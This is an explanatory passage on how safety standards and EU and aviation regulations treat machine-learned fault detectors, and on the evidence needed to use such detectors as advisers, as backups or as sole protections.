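The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and does not permit AI in safety functions, according to Lundteigen. She gives four reasons. Training data specify a network's task only implicitly, so engineers can't check the network against a complete specification. Reviewers can't read the network for design faults as they would ordinary code. It is hard to understand, and it may behave unexpectedly if its performance degrades or its training data were incomplete.

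These four objections don't all apply to every detector in use. Once fitted, the tank's PCA detector is a fixed formula with two limits, so an engineer can work out its response to any reading by hand, and only the doubt about its data remains. All four apply to a neural network with millions of weights.

Engineers raised similar objections to programmable controllers in the 1980s. Safety systems then used relays, and many specialists distrusted software because it was less transparent, could contain faults that went unnoticed for years and was easy to change. The industry responded by developing methods for writing and checking safety software, which led to IEC 61508 in 1998. This history suggests that a ban can be temporary, though the solution was to restrict safety programs to simple forms that people could verify, and it is not clear that large neural networks can be restricted in the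 same way.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) identifies ways to use AI in developing, diagnosing and carrying out safety functions. Lundteigen reports that work to turn it into a formal standard is under way. For cars, ISO published a specification on AI and safety, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It adds to ISO 26262 and is provisional, a step below a full standard.

Aviation has moved furthest towards detailed rules, but they were still unfinished in late 2026. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, the agency released a draft third issue of its guidance for ten weeks of comment. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in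 the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by September the agency was moving towards requirements for each domain of aviation.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels: automated analysis with no link to decisions (level 0), assistance to people (level 1), automatic action under human oversight (level 2), and operation with little or no human intervention (level 3). A program that helps a mechanic interpret gearbox data would be at level 1. One that switched off an elevator's actuator by itself would be at level 2 or higher.

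The technical standard that would explain how to develop such a system is also late. The aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting material to follow in 2027.

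The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these obligations and narrowed the definition. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in products already covered by their own EU safety laws.

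The August 2028 date applies directly only to products in section A of the Act's first annex, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Aircraft are in a separate section, and the Act applies to them through EASA's own rules, which is the purpose of the agency's November 2025 proposal. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery. According to EUROGIP (2026), a French organisation that follows workplace safety policy, the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, so a manufacturer should not need two assessments.

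Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that this leaves workers without guaranteed protection in the meantime. Their example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not apply the emergency brake, with no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only to assist users or optimise performance have none. The high-risk rules would therefore probably not cover a maintenance detector unless its failure would endanger someone. Since the provider states the intended purpose, it has a reason to describe its detector as a maintenance tool even if operators come to depend on it.

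### A learned detector as adviser

A learned detector is easiest to introduce if it only advises people and every existing protection stays in place. If it misses a fault, the plant is then as safe as it was before. The detector mostly needs evidence about false alarms, as in the CAA's gearbox trials, and about whether its warnings are useful. EASA's paper takes a similar view of AI tools that aviation companies use. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need it if people rely on the output without verifying it.

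A detector can become part of the protection without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose inspectors check the tanks every month, so a leak stays hidden for half a month on average. The company installs a detector that catches 90% of leaks immediately and, because it works well, cuts inspections to one a year. The 10% of leaks that the detector misses now stay hidden for six months on average, which raises the average over all leaks to 0.6 months. The tanks are slightly less safe than before, and their protection now depends on a detector without the evidence for that role. EASA warns that operators may trust such systems too much or too little, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

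### A learned detector beside a conventional one

A learned detector can also act automatically while an independent conventional system can still shut the plant down. The learned detector can trigger a shutdown but never block one, so a dangerous event goes unstopped only if both systems fail.

If a conventional shutdown fails on 1% of demands and a learned detector misses 20% of dangerous events, only 0.2% get past both, provided the failures are independent. A cautious designer would still claim a 1% failure rate, because both may miss the same events and demonstrating 0.2% directly would take about 1,500 demands without a failure. That claim doesn't depend on the learned detector, so nobody has to prove how much it improves safety.

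False alarms become the main worry, particularly in a chemical plant, where restarting after a needless shutdown is itself risky. Designers can limit the damage from false alarms by letting the learned detector take only mild actions, such as reducing the load, and leaving drastic ones to the conventional system. Conformal calibration is useful here because it controls the false alarm rate.

### A learned detector as the protection itself

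The case for relying on a learned detector alone is strongest where no conventional detector works. If a limit check cannot detect a certain kind of crack, a network that catches 80% of them is clearly better. The existing vibration limits gave no alert for the cracked pinion in 2002, and a simple formula cannot recognise a person stepping in front of a forklift. Lundteigen acknowledges that training can prepare AI for more situations than designers first thought of, which could make a system safer.

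Supporters of machine-learned detectors can also point out that physics-based detectors rely on assumptions that have failed in service, and that the required evidence can sometimes be obtained. For a SIL 1 function that acts less than once a year, the numerical target is failure on fewer than one demand in ten. Detecting 29 representative events without a miss supports that target, and detecting 299 would support SIL 2. The neural network that detected misfires in Aston Martin's DB9 is a precedent, although a missed misfire was unlikely to hurt anyone.

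Test evidence covers only the conditions sampled, and learned detectors can fail badly when a load or a sensor changes. Retraining a detector may also invalidate the earlier evidence. Passing a numerical test would not be enough to satisfy IEC 61508, which regulates the design process as well as the failure rate. At SIL 3 or SIL 4, testing alone becomes impractical for most products. Engineers can then support a physics-based detector with analysis that they can check, which is mostly not possible for a large neural network.

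The disagreement is over whether anyone can bound a network's behavior on inputs absent from its training data. Engineers sometimes can for small networks or formulas such as PCA. For large networks, relying on the detector alone seems defensible when the failure target is modest, faults are common enough to count, the system has a safe state such as a stopped pump, and no conventional detector can do the job. A flight control computer meets almost none of these conditions because its failure target is extremely strict, its faults are rare, and an aircraft cannot stop in midair.
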